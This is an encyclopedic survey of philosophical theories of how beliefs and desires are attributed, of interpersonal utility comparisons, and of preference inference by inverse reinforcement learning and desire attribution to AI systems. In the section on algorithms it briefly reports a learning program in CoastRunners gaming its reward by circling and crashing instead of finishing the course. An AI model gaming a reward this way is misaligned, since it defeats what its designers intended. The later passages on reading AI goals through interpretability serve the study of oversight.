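Suppose first that evidence sometimes permits more than one belief. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl might conclude that the next one will be green, a cautious Karl might not, and neither would be irrational. Each Karl loves green emeralds and blue emeralds equally, and each goes looking for the next one. The bold Karl goes because he expects it to be green, and the cautious Karl goes partly because it might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci ask what could make it true that only the bold Karl believes the next emerald will be green, if the two also match in all their other dispositions.

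Suppose that evidence always supports exactly one set of beliefs. The interpreter gives Karl those beliefs, and then whatever desires would make his actions sensible. If a gambler bets heavily on tails after five heads, the interpreter can say that he knows the coin is fair and happens to love betting on tails. This method makes Karl perfectly rational almost whatever he does, which is absurd. Williams could avoid this result if many desires were irrational in themselves, because the interpreter would then often have to choose between an irrational desire and an irrational belief. But Buchanan and Dogramaci think that, leaving morality aside, there are few such desires or none. They point out that preferring one colour of gemstone to another is not irrational.

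Williams has another possible reply. In the book, he assigns contents to recurring inner states and not just to the whole person, so the interpreter can't choose new beliefs for Karl each time he acts. Pautz offers an example of this as an objection. Throughout Sally's life, one of her brain states arises when she sees a lion and makes her run away. Then, once, a pebble triggers it and she reaches for the pebble. The interpretation that makes the best sense of that state over her whole life implies that she briefly believes a lion is there. Pautz thinks she plainly doesn't believe that.

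His verdict seems right, but the example also shows how the theory can allow for irrationality. If the state that leads the gambler to bet also makes him surprised whenever a run of heads continues, the belief that tails is due may fit that state better than a love of tails does. Similarly, the bold Karl may have an inner state that the cautious Karl lacks. Williams can then allow for ordinary mistakes without a long list of irrational desires, but the interpreter must then rely on facts about Karl's brain as well as on reasons.

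Siantonas develops the theory differently, proposing that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent is best disposed to *know* things. That standard applies more directly to beliefs than to desires, since Vera can know where the rust is and still want the rust for no further reason.

### Agents with other reasons

The creature that craves ammonia poses no problem for Williams, because it and its interpreter share the same general reason, to get what keeps one alive.

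A more alien creature might differ from us in which general considerations count as reasons. For example, its own survival might give it no reason to do anything. Williams says his approach should apply to an alien psychology, but that we would need either an account of how alien minds work and of "alien rationality", or a theory of rationality general enough to presuppose nothing about the human mind. He says we have neither. Our ordinary theories of good reasoning are about people, and may depend on assumptions such as that beliefs have parts like the words of a sentence.

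If the standards can vary between species, something has to determine which standards apply to each. Otherwise an interpreter could always make an alien count as more rational by changing the standards to suit what it does. For beliefs, Williams favours the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal conditions. An alien's way of forming beliefs might meet this test even if it were nothing like ours. The test for basic desires is less clear, because they have no aim as obvious as truth. If the test were what desires evolved to achieve, a creature might have reason to want only what helped its ancestors reproduce, and few people think that is true of humans.

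Pautz objects to the way Williams ties reasons to functions. If an exact duplicate of Sally formed by chance in an otherwise lifeless world, its parts would have no functions, because nothing selected them for anything. Williams accepts that the duplicate's experiences would give it no reason to believe anything round and red is there. Pautz thinks the way things look to it must give it such a reason. He also asks what makes some basic desires more reasonable than others, and suggests that feelings such as pain and pleasure may provide the reasons.

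Pautz's other objections concern how a mind has to work. Williams originally required each belief and desire to correspond to a separate inner state, in order to exclude Blockhead, a robot that responds exactly as Sally would by looking up each response in a gigantic table. But Pautz imagines that one of our ancestors has a twin, and that the twin's behaviour comes from a neural network that doesn't divide into separate beliefs. If the twin sees a tomato as vividly as the ancestor does and reaches for it in the same way, it is hard to deny that she thinks it is there.

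Williams conceded the point and revised the theory. He says he doesn't want to assume that octopuses, aliens, groups or future artificial intelligences think in anything like sentences. Some thinkers might use something more like maps. The interpreter should therefore choose whichever interpretation makes a creature most rational, among those that suit its way of thinking. The revised theory still excludes Blockhead, because the interpretations that suit Sally don't suit a lookup table. On this theory, an agent can have desires without a mind organised much like ours, so long as it responds to reasons.

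Williams and Pautz also disagree about what a creature without language can want. Pautz imagines that Sally has a hidden mechanism that makes her scratch her head whenever there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her. He thinks she doesn't want to scratch her head when there are that many, since to her it just looks like a lot of sand. Williams replies with the example of a herder who has no language but remembers each sheep entering a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If she adjusts the number as her flock changes, she seems to want exactly eleven sheep in the pen. Williams thinks she could in principle want a precise number in the millions if her memory were good enough. The two views are closer than they look, because Sally's mechanism is cut off from the rest of her mind, while the herder's count draws on her memories and changes with her plans.

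### The trilemma

Williams starts with perception and reasons, but many interpretationists have hoped to start with preferences and decision theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether someone who knew every physical fact about an agent, Karla, could use this second method to work out her beliefs and desires. The method would have to exclude every wrong interpretation, and it couldn't use facts about her mind that the interpreter hadn't yet worked out. They argue that every existing theory fails in at least one of three ways.

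In Jeffrey's theory, as the example of Vera's parcels showed, an agent's preferences may not determine which of two things she thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that this is also a problem for Davidson's method of translation. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when her degree of belief in it is above 0.5. Her preferences may fit both an interpretation on which she gives one sentence 0.6 and another 0.4, and an interpretation with the numbers reversed. An interpreter who wants the sentences she holds true to be true will then translate her differently depending on which interpretation he picks.

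Savage's theory doesn't apply to ordinary agents. It requires Karla to have preferences about constant acts, which have the same result whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but Karla may think even those impossible. If having beliefs and desires consisted in meeting Savage's conditions, nobody would have either. Prospect theory wouldn't help, because it replaces degrees of belief with "decision weights" and leaves open exactly which degrees of belief these correspond to.

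Some ways of making Karla's degrees of belief unique use information the interpreter cannot have. James Joyce adds facts about which things she thinks more likely than others, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer". The interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but her choice won't show which conditional she prefers. He can't find out by asking her, because he doesn't yet understand her word for "if".

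Substantive rationality could help with the first problem. Vera's preferences as she waited for the post fitted both an interpretation on which her degree of belief in rust was 0.2 and one on which it was 0.4. Suppose her past deliveries make any degree of belief from 0.15 to 0.25 reasonable. If the interpreter applies the Bolker-Jeffrey formulas to the first interpretation, a degree of belief of 0.15 gives rust a desirability of 20 and money about −5.5, while 0.25 gives them 12 and about −6.7. He still can't say exactly how much she wants rust, but he can now say that she would be more pleased to get rust than upset to get money, which her preferences alone left open. He has used her reasons for belief without assuming that rust is worth wanting.

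If the evidence allows a wide range of reasonable opinions, this approach leaves many interpretations possible. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that Williams's theory still leaves open which interpretation is correct, for reasons Hattiangadi gives elsewhere.

The second problem seems easier to avoid. Williams looks for the interpretation that makes Karla *most* rational, so Karla doesn't have to meet any theorem's conditions perfectly. She can have a few circular preferences, and she needn't have any view about constant acts. But the interpreter then needs a way to compare different kinds of irrationality. Buchanan and Dogramaci note that neither Williams nor Lewis nor Pautz says how to measure an agent's overall rationality, though they are willing to accept that some cases have no definite answer.

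Whether Williams avoids the third problem depends on two further claims. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter must know Karla's evidence, and how likely she thought things were beforehand, to say what she ought to believe. Williams can answer the point about evidence if the functions of her perceptual states fix what those states represent, since facts about functions are not facts about her beliefs. To answer the point about her earlier opinions, he needs facts about which starting opinions are reasonable. He treats facts about justification as additional to the physical facts. If an interpreter could know the facts about justification by reflection alone, using them would be no less legitimate than using the principle of charity. Otherwise, he could know every physical fact about Karla and still not be able to work out what she wants.

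## 2003 to 2023: comparing how strongly two agents want something

An interpreter who knows what two people want may still not know which of them wants it more. If Vera prefers a bucket of rust to a week by the sea and her neighbour prefers the opposite, their preferences alone don't show whose is stronger. People make such *interpersonal comparisons* all the time, as when friends go for a walk because one of them hates running and the other only slightly dislikes walking. But many economists have denied that these comparisons have any empirical meaning. As List (2002) recounts in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions, because neither can look into the other's mind.

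### Chowder or tomato soup

Richard Jeffrey described two children, Adam and Eve, who have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and is indifferent to chowder. They agree to have the chowder because they both think Adam's preference is stronger.

Suppose an interpreter has measured each child's utilities by offering gambles, as Ramsey's interpreter did with Vera. The first two columns of numbers below show hypothetical results. In the last two columns, he has multiplied Eve's utilities by 10.

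| Soup | Adam | Eve | Total | Eve, rescaled | Total with Eve rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowder | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| Tomato | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |

The rescaling only changes the unit, so it affects none of Eve's choices. But it changes which soup has the larger total, from chowder to tomato soup. So an interpreter who knew every choice the children would ever make still could not tell which soup would satisfy their preferences more.

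He could also add 100 to both of Eve's original utilities. This wouldn't change which soup has the larger total, but it would change which child seems worse off. If they have the chowder, Eve is worse off than Adam on the original scale (4 against 10) and much better off on the new one (104 against 10). Somebody who wanted to help the worse-off child would therefore need to know how the zeros of the two scales compare, and somebody who wanted the largest total would need to know how the units compare.

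The children's confidence that Adam cares more doesn't show that he does. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that people may believe in such comparisons and base decisions on them even if there is no fact about who wants something more.

### Lining up the scales

The simplest proposal is to give everybody's best outcome a utility of 1 and everybody's worst a utility of 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is justified if utility just means the satisfaction of preferences, though he didn't think morality should be concerned with utility of this kind. The rule assumes a shared structure in which everyone's desires cover the same range of strength, but it doesn't require people to want the same things. Vera's best outcome might be a lifetime's supply of rust, and her neighbour's a house by the sea.

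There is little reason to believe this. Rossi notes that two people can have the same utility on such a scale even if one wants everything ten times as intensely as the other. The rule also makes comparisons depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose Adam prefers chowder by 0.3 on this scale and Eve prefers tomato soup by 0.4, so the rule favors tomato soup. Then Eve hears about shipwrecks, and drowning becomes her worst outcome, twice as far below her best as the old one was. Her preference for tomato soup shrinks to 0.2 and the rule now favors chowder, though she likes both soups as much as before.

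The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1955 that the same psychological laws govern everyone's satisfactions. If two people have similar preferences and similar expressive reactions, he thought, it would be bad science to suppose that some hidden difference made one of them more satisfied. Where people do differ, factors such as upbringing and health should explain the difference through laws that apply to both. This also assumes shared structure, because two people could obey the same laws and still want quite different things.

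Harsanyi also described a way to apply the idea by imagining being someone else. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, explains that a spectator imagines being various people, with their tastes, and ranks the lives they might lead. For example, she compares being Adam facing tomato soup with being Eve facing chowder. Harsanyi supposed that all spectators would arrive at the same ranking. Goldman suggested something similar using simulation, and Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, argues that under certain conditions simulation may leave room for a scientifically acceptable way to compare people. But if Eve feels everything ten times as intensely as the spectator does, the spectator will imagine Eve's disappointment at a tenth of its real strength. To correct for this, the spectator would already have to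 know about the difference.

Davidson objected to Harsanyi in a 1986 essay. Suppose one labourer accepts lower wages than another because he is stronger and finds the work less tiring. We may want to say that he minds the work less. But we could multiply all his utilities by 10 and still explain every wage either man accepts, so Davidson thought the comparison added nothing to the explanation.

Davidson did think that interpersonal comparisons have a basis. An interpreter can attribute desires to somebody only by fitting them into a pattern with his own, so Davidson concluded that the interpreter's central values already serve as a common standard. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes this as projecting parts of our own minds onto other people as we come to understand them. Davidson's proposal is the only one of these that assumes shared desires,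 because the interpreter's standard includes what he values for its own sake as well as his standards of consistency.

Otto, who hopes for a storm at the village fair, would be hard to place on such a standard because he shares so few of his interpreter's basic desires. Even if two people both want to avoid pain, one may want to avoid it more than the other. After completing Davidson's own procedure for interpretation, the interpreter can still multiply all Vera's desirabilities by 10 without changing anything he has found. If interpretation had already built in a common standard for the *strength* of desires, it should have ruled this out.

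### Whether more evidence would help

In a 2003 paper in *Erkenntnis*, List asked what would follow if an interpreter could observe people's facial expressions, heartbeats or brain activity, or how quickly they choose, as well as what they choose. Suppose Adam's heart speeds up by ten beats a minute when he learns that there will be chowder rather than tomato soup, and Eve's by two when she learns the reverse. If a beat indicates the same amount of desire in both children, Adam's preference is five times as strong as Eve's. But if a beat indicates ten times as much desire in Eve, her preference is twice as strong as his.

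The interpreter therefore has to assume that the same strength of desire produces the same observable signs in both children. Observing more signs can't confirm this, because interpreting each one requires the same assumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another without anyone being able to discover the difference.

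List distinguishes *underdetermined* comparisons, where all the evidence fits more than one answer, from *indeterminate* ones, where there is also no fact about which answer is right. He argues that even indeterminacy wouldn't make comparisons impossible, and draws a parallel with Quine. No evidence about another English speaker could exclude every odd translation of her word "rabbit", such as "undetached rabbit part". People still translate it as "rabbit", and this isn't arbitrary, because that translation is the simplest and the convention is well established. Likewise, people could adopt the equal rate as a convention, unless they found some reason to reject it.

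List's other suggestion is to choose conditions, such as severe deprivation and having plenty of everything, and stipulate that each has the same utility for everybody. This assumes that people share some desires and have them equally strongly. But he also allows the conditions to differ from person to person, so Vera's idea of plenty could include rust. The proposal then assumes only that the gap in utility between deprivation and plenty is the same size for each person, which is much like the rule about best and worst outcomes.

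A convention of either kind would help groups make decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, without interpersonal comparisons, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking meets four modest conditions. The method must work whatever people want. If everyone is better off with one option than another, it must rank that option higher. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. No one person may always get her way. List shows that comparing either zeros or units would be enough to escape this result. Agreeing on a line between positive and negative utility for each person would also be enough, even if nobody could compare people on the same side of it.

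Rossi argues that assuming comparable strengths doesn't explain any more behaviour, because the fact that Adam's desire is comparable with somebody else's doesn't cause him to do anything. A theory with one rate for everybody is simpler than a theory with a different rate for each person, but a sceptic can explain what each child does without mentioning a rate, and that theory is at least as simple.

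A convention also can't explain what makes it true that Adam wants the chowder more than Eve wants the tomato soup. Under a different convention, people would have given a different answer about the same two children, though neither child would have changed.

### Ann, Bob and their doubles

Williams addresses this question in "Affect, Desire and Interpretation" (2023). He assumes there are facts about who wants something more, and asks what could make them true. His test cases begin with two women whose lives and tastes are mostly like the reader's. On Monday, Ann hates walking and hates running slightly less. Ann\* loves walking and loves running even more. It seems clear that Ann\* wants to go running more than Ann does.

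During the week, Ann's mood darkens. She takes less and less pleasure in her friends and her work, until she hates almost everything roughly as much as she has always hated walking and running. Ann\*'s mood brightens until she loves almost everything. By Friday, their utilities differ only in that Ann\*'s are all higher by the same amount. Offered running or television, both go running, Ann because it is less awful than television and Ann\* because it is more delightful.

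The rule about best and worst outcomes fails here. Williams points out that on Friday it would assign running the same utility for both women, though one hates running and the other loves it.

An interpreter could still tell Ann and Ann\* apart by what they say. If asked whether television is as good as it used to be, Ann would say it is worse and Ann\* would say it is better. So Williams adds two men who never changed. Bob starts on Monday with the desires Ann had on Friday, and Bob\* starts with the desires Ann\* had on Friday. Their lives have otherwise been as similar as possible. Here are invented utilities for them.

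| How to spend the afternoon | Bob | Bob\* |
|---|---|---|
| Running | −2 | 8 |
| Walking | −3 | 7 |
| Television | −6 | 4 |

Each of Bob\*'s utilities is 10 higher than Bob's, so they make the same choices, including between gambles. A coin toss between running and television is worth −4 to Bob and 6 to Bob\*, and both would rather go for a walk. Neither can report a happier or gloomier past. Jeffrey's theory gives a tautology a desirability of 0, but this zero point doesn't help either, because desirability then only measures how much each man would welcome news compared with what he already expects.

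Williams's earlier theory rules out some rescaling of an agent's utilities, because it takes account of the agent's reasons for wanting things. It would be unreasonable to prefer granary bread to white by as much as one prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured. If some things are worth wanting to a certain degree, an interpreter can favour utilities of about that size, and then compare how strongly two people want something.

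But Bob and Bob\* have seen and heard the same things, and their choices have had the same results, so they seem to have the same reasons to want things. Their choices alone didn't settle how strongly each wants to run compared with the other. With reasons added, the theory would assign them the same utilities, and so wrongly imply that Bob\* wants to run no more than Bob does.

### A common scale of feeling

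Running feels unpleasant to Bob and pleasant to Bob\*, though the effort and the wind in their faces are the same. Williams borrows an account of pleasure from the philosopher Eden Lin, on which pleasantness is a feeling added to an experience or a belief. Two people can get the same sensation from hot chilli, for example, but only one may enjoy it. Williams also adopts the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's view that such feelings vary in how pleasant or unpleasant they are and in how much they arouse us. Anxiety is unpleasant and high in arousal, for instance, while relaxed happiness is pleasant and low in arousal.

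He also assumes that everybody's feelings belong to the same range, as one might assume about everybody's colour experiences. If so, there is a fact about whether Bob\* enjoys running more than somebody else enjoys chilli.

The remaining step is to connect feeling with desire. Williams rejects Pautz's suggestion that feelings give us reasons to want things. Honest criticism of our work often upsets us, but being upset doesn't give us a reason to want the criticism less, and it would be better to calm down. He proposes instead that we should have a feeling of a certain strength about something we believe to be the case only if we have a basic desire for it of the same strength, positive or negative. We can meet this requirement by changing either the feeling or the desire. If Otto is delighted to hear that a storm has flattened the tents, he would do better to stop being delighted than to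 start wanting storms.

The requirement covers only basic desires, because we can welcome something as a means or a sign without enjoying it in itself. In one of Williams's examples, a monarch loves a general but loves the kingdom more, and learns that the general has died to save the kingdom. The news is good on balance, but the monarch should be sad about the death as well as glad that the kingdom was saved.

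An interpreter can now separate Bob from Bob\*. Suppose Bob's utilities are reasonable and his feelings match them. If the interpreter gives Bob\* the same utilities, Bob\*'s wants are reasonable but his feelings are far too positive for them. If the interpreter raises Bob\*'s utilities by 10, they match his feelings but are higher than is reasonable. Williams holds that the fit among an agent's attitudes generally comes first, and that what is worth wanting mostly breaks ties. So Bob\* has the higher utilities, and wants to run more than Bob does.

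This approach assumes shared structure but no shared desires. If Vera's pleasure at getting rust is as intense as her neighbour's at getting to the sea, they want these things equally. The approach would also apply to the soup, because feelings ten times as strong would indicate preferences ten times as strong.

Williams supports the matching requirement by appealing to the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that we live well by enjoying things that are good for us. If we should both enjoy and want these things, a mismatch between how much we enjoy them and how much we want them shows that something has gone wrong. But Williams concedes that Kagan sees nothing wrong with enjoying a good thing too much, and that the argument might support only a weaker rule, that we should want good things at least as much as we enjoy them. That rule would set only a minimum strength for Bob\*'s desires.

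Jevons might also ask how anyone could know that two people's feelings belong to the same range. Williams assumes this without argument. He is asking what makes comparisons true, so he doesn't need a way to check them, but someone who doubts that desires are comparable may doubt the same about feelings. He does say that feelings guide what we do absent-mindedly, as when someone who has decided to save a chocolate bar for later finds he has eaten another piece. Perhaps Bob\* would drift towards his running shoes when Bob never would. An interpreter might notice this even though their deliberate choices are the same.

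### Muted feelings, and none

Suppose Nora has always felt everything at half the usual strength. Her sister Jean feels things at the usual strength, and they make the same choices in the same circumstances. Each has given up her job to look after a sick child. If a desire must be as strong as the feelings that go with it, Nora's desire for her child to recover is half as strong as Jean's. Some people may accept this, but others will say that Nora wants it just as much and merely feels less.

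Williams allows that feelings can fail to match desires. He imagines someone who has devoted her life to fighting climate change but gets angrier when a stranger cuts into a queue than she does about the climate. Her choices show that she cares far more about the climate, so her feelings must be at fault. But her choices can show this only because her feelings are out of proportion to one another. Nora's are in perfect proportion, and no choice of hers could show that they are all too weak. An interpreter could conclude that only by giving more weight to what is worth wanting, which Williams allows in principle if it makes an agent much more reasonable. But an interpreter who did the same for Bob\* would again be saying that Bob\* wants to run no more than Bob does.

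The comparison would be harder still with a creature whose feelings were unlike any of ours. The researchers who studied farmed mink only had to compare different desires in the same animals. On this view, whether a mink wants its pool as much as a tired runner wants a bath depends on whether mink and human feelings lie on one scale. If they don't, the mink can still want the pool more than the nest, but the comparison with the runner may have no answer.

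The last case is an agent who makes consistent choices and learns from evidence but has never felt anything. Taken literally, the matching requirement places no constraint on her, because she has no feelings that need to match a desire. An interpreter can then rely on her reasons instead, and two such agents who made the same choices in the same circumstances would want things equally strongly. This seems acceptable because, unlike with Bob and Bob\*, there is no hidden delight or misery for the interpreter to miss. But it works only if reasons determine how much a thing is worth wanting, and not just which things are better than others. Otherwise, there may be no fact about which of two unfeeling agents wants something more.

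Williams sometimes applies the requirement in the other direction too, so that anyone who wants to know something for its own sake ought to feel bad about realising that she doesn't know it. On that reading, the unfeeling agent fails the requirement for every basic desire she has. An interpreter could reduce the mismatch by halving all her utilities, which wouldn't change her choices, and could then halve them again. No interpretation would be best, because there would always be another on which she wanted everything less. The one-way version avoids this problem and is enough to distinguish Bob from Bob\*.

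## 2018 to 2026: inferring preferences by algorithm and attributing desires to AI systems

Computer scientists came to the interpreter's problem for practical reasons. An engineer who trains a machine often gives it a *reward function*, which scores each possible action in each situation, and the machine learns to get a high score. But it is hard to write one that captures what the engineer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learning program never finished the course, because it got more points by driving in circles, crashing as it went. Some researchers therefore hoped that a machine could work out what people want by watching them.

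### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse* reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, looks for a reward function that would make sense of observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high score on a given reward function. Reward plays much the same part here as utility. A machine that could identify what people want might find a better way to get it than they do, which it could not do by only copying them.

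Suppose a machine watches Vera, who loves rust, reach a fork in a lane. The left path leads to a scrapyard with a view of the sea, and the right path leads to a bank. She goes left. The machine can't yet tell whether she wants the rust or the view, but it can find out by watching her at another fork where the two are on different paths. If an agent always acts optimally, observing her in enough different environments removes every ambiguity of this kind. Only the zero and unit of the scale that measures her desires remain undetermined, which is harmless because neither affects her choices.

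People don't always act optimally, so many researchers assume that people are *noisily* rational, usually using the formula that Lucas and colleagues used for Squirrel and his discs. The formula allows for random slips but not for repeated mistakes of the same kind. Suppose Ned intends to go to bed early but stays up watching films nine nights in ten. The formula gives staying up a utility higher than an early night by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. A machine that relied on this estimate would presumably try to help Ned by suggesting another film, although he may prefer sleep and be repeating the same mistake.

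### A reward and a way of pursuing it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented at a conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could infer without assuming anything about how well people pursue what they want. They represented a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p, the *planner*, is whatever turns R into behaviour, including all her skills, biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives her *policy*, which specifies what she would do in every situation.

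To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the machine already has her whole policy and an accurate model of how the world works. It can therefore predict everything she will do, so watching her longer can't help. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose Vera's whole policy consists of one choice, between rust and money, and she takes the rust. Here are three ways to split it.

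| Interpretation | Reward for rust | Reward for money | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Rust |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Rust |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes rust whatever the rewards are | Rust |

The anti-rational interpretation is the rational one with two signs changed. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function R to the policy p gives for −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so the interpreter could replace the zeros in the last row with any numbers. Every reward function therefore fits Vera's behaviour, including one on which she hates rust more than anything else.

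Offering her more choices or Ramsey's gambles doesn't help, because the anti-rational Vera always takes the worst option, or the gamble with the lowest expected utility. Davidson's interpreter had a similar problem when he recorded all of Vera's preferences the wrong way round. He could correct this by assuming that people tend to bring about what they want, but on the anti-rational interpretation Vera reliably does the opposite.

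A machine that tried to help her could go badly wrong. Suppose it has to fetch her either rust or money, and rewards can range from −1 to 1. If it fetches rust when rust is worth −1 to her and money is worth 1, she is 2 worse off than if it had fetched money, which is the largest loss possible. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that a machine with no information about the reward function can't, in general, do better than this, because whatever it does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half the largest possible.

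### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the theory that an agent wants the opposite of everything she pursues. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The program for the anti-rational Vera is the program for the rational Vera with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer.

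Some useless explanations are likely to be simpler than the right one. Suppose the shortest program that produces Vera's behaviour is 1,000 bits long (the numbers are invented). Any explanation of her behaviour also has to produce it, so none can be much shorter. "She wants nothing and just does this", followed by the 1,000-bit program, might take 1,010 bits. So might "whatever she does has a reward of 1, and everything else has 0". Even if the shortest program works by giving rust a high score, the interpreter can use the same program and call all of it the planner.

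A sensible explanation of Vera's behaviour also has to say which parts of it are mistakes and how large they are, though nobody needs to know this to predict what she will do. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what chocolate is worth to one of these people, an interpreter has to decide how much of her offer came from the digits. Interpreters might disagree about this, since judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even one person may change her mind after hearing an argument.

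Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the useless explanations, but they only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. Their proof is restricted to programming languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, because otherwise somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Vera was a single character. This restriction seems fair, since an interpreter who could choose the right special language would already know what Vera wanted.

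Lewis's preference for natural contents is a different standard of simplicity. It counts against the explanation that Vera wants whatever she happens to do, because those actions may have little in common. But it does little to decide whether she hates rust or loves it, because the two desires are about equally natural.

Many philosophers would say that the anti-rational Vera isn't possible, because wanting rust partly means tending to do what one thinks will produce it. They may well be right, but this is an assumption about her planner, and the result shows only that the machine needs some such assumption. This assumption also doesn't help much with Ned, because he mostly gets what he wants whether he prefers films or is bad at going to bed.

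### What further assumptions recover

An interpreter can make progress with Ned by assuming that he makes a particular kind of mistake, such as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give things much less weight as soon as there is any delay. Suppose Ned values a film at 6 and feeling rested the next day at 10, but divides each value by 1 plus the number of days he has to wait. When the film is about to start, it counts for 6 and feeling rested counts for 10/2 = 5, so he stays up. A day earlier, the film counted for 6/2 = 3 and feeling rested for 10/3, or about 3.3, so he planned an early night.

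If Ned hides the remote control on Monday and hunts for it on Tuesday, this model can explain both actions, and it implies that he values rest more than films. Armstrong and Mindermann recount that Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs in 2015 that infer such biases and a person's preferences at the same time. But the behaviour alone doesn't show that Tuesday's choice is the mistake. Ned might instead show his real preference when the film is in front of him, and plan badly because he forgets how much he enjoys films.

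A machine might also learn what mistakes people make, without its designers having to list them. If we already know what some people want in some tasks, the machine can compare this with what they do to learn a planner, a model of how people act on what they want. It can then use the planner to infer what other people want. Or it can start with a noisily rational planner, watch many tasks, and change the planner only as far as the behaviour requires. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested both approaches. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method needed approximate planners, and the errors they introduced outweighed the benefit of learning.

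All these methods assume something about structure, but none requires Ned to want what the machine's designer wants. Learning from known cases does require somebody to have found out what a few people want. The methods also work for Vera if she makes the same kinds of mistakes as other people.

The designer could instead have the machine assume that everyone's rewards are like the designer's own. This overlap assumption would rule out the interpretation on which Ned hates being rested. But without an assumption about planners, the machine could infer that Vera loves money and keeps picking up rust by mistake. It could attribute the designer's desires to anybody and explain every difference in behaviour as incompetence. An overlap assumption therefore can't replace an assumption about structure, because shared desires explain behaviour only if there is some limit on how badly people pursue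 them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions *normative*. They point out that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Ned complains every morning about having stayed up, and his friends might cite this as evidence that staying up was a mistake. That inference relies on another plausible assumption about how minds work, that people tend to regret mistakes more than they regret getting what they wanted.

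### A Valentine's Day party

Philosophers have meanwhile asked whether AI systems have desires of their own. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some probably do. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a large language model (a neural network that generates text) with a memory and a planning routine.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with a language model that is now long out of date. Each agent starts with an English description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes and uses the model to pick out important memories and write a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

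If desires are dispositions to act on one's beliefs, this agent seems to want a party. Interpretationism also supports attributing that desire to it, because it would be hard to explain how its conversations are related without that goal. But if desires are dispositions to enjoy things, the agent has none unless it can feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, wanting to do the right thing but taking no pleasure in it.

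The argument doesn't assume that the agent must want what we want. It would work just as well if somebody replaced the sentence about the party with one about collecting rust, and the agent went door to door asking for old gates. The party goal is easy to interpret, though, because a person wrote it in English and parties are familiar.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a harder case, because it needn't have any file that lists its goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether these models are disposed to act in the way that beliefs and desires require.

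One of their examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Li's team then trained a smaller program, called a *probe*, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the team changed the activity corresponding to one square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

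This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board. But it learned to continue lists of moves, not to win, so it could represent every piece correctly without favouring either side. Goldstein and Levinstein say that whether a chatbot has desires depends mainly on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

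### Looking inside

Lewis supposed that we knew every physical fact about Karl, which nobody ever will. Engineers come much closer to this with an AI system, since they can read its structure and internal activity and run it again under different conditions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, in which a second system would examine an AI system and keep a list of its beliefs and goals. For example, the log might record that a chess program has the goal of winning, assigns a 0.8 probability to winning if it moves its queen, and therefore has the goal of moving its queen.

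Chalmers stresses that finding a concept inside a system isn't enough to identify the system's goals. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may have the goal of killing humans or the goal of not killing them. He thinks current methods are better at finding concepts and something like beliefs than at finding goals.

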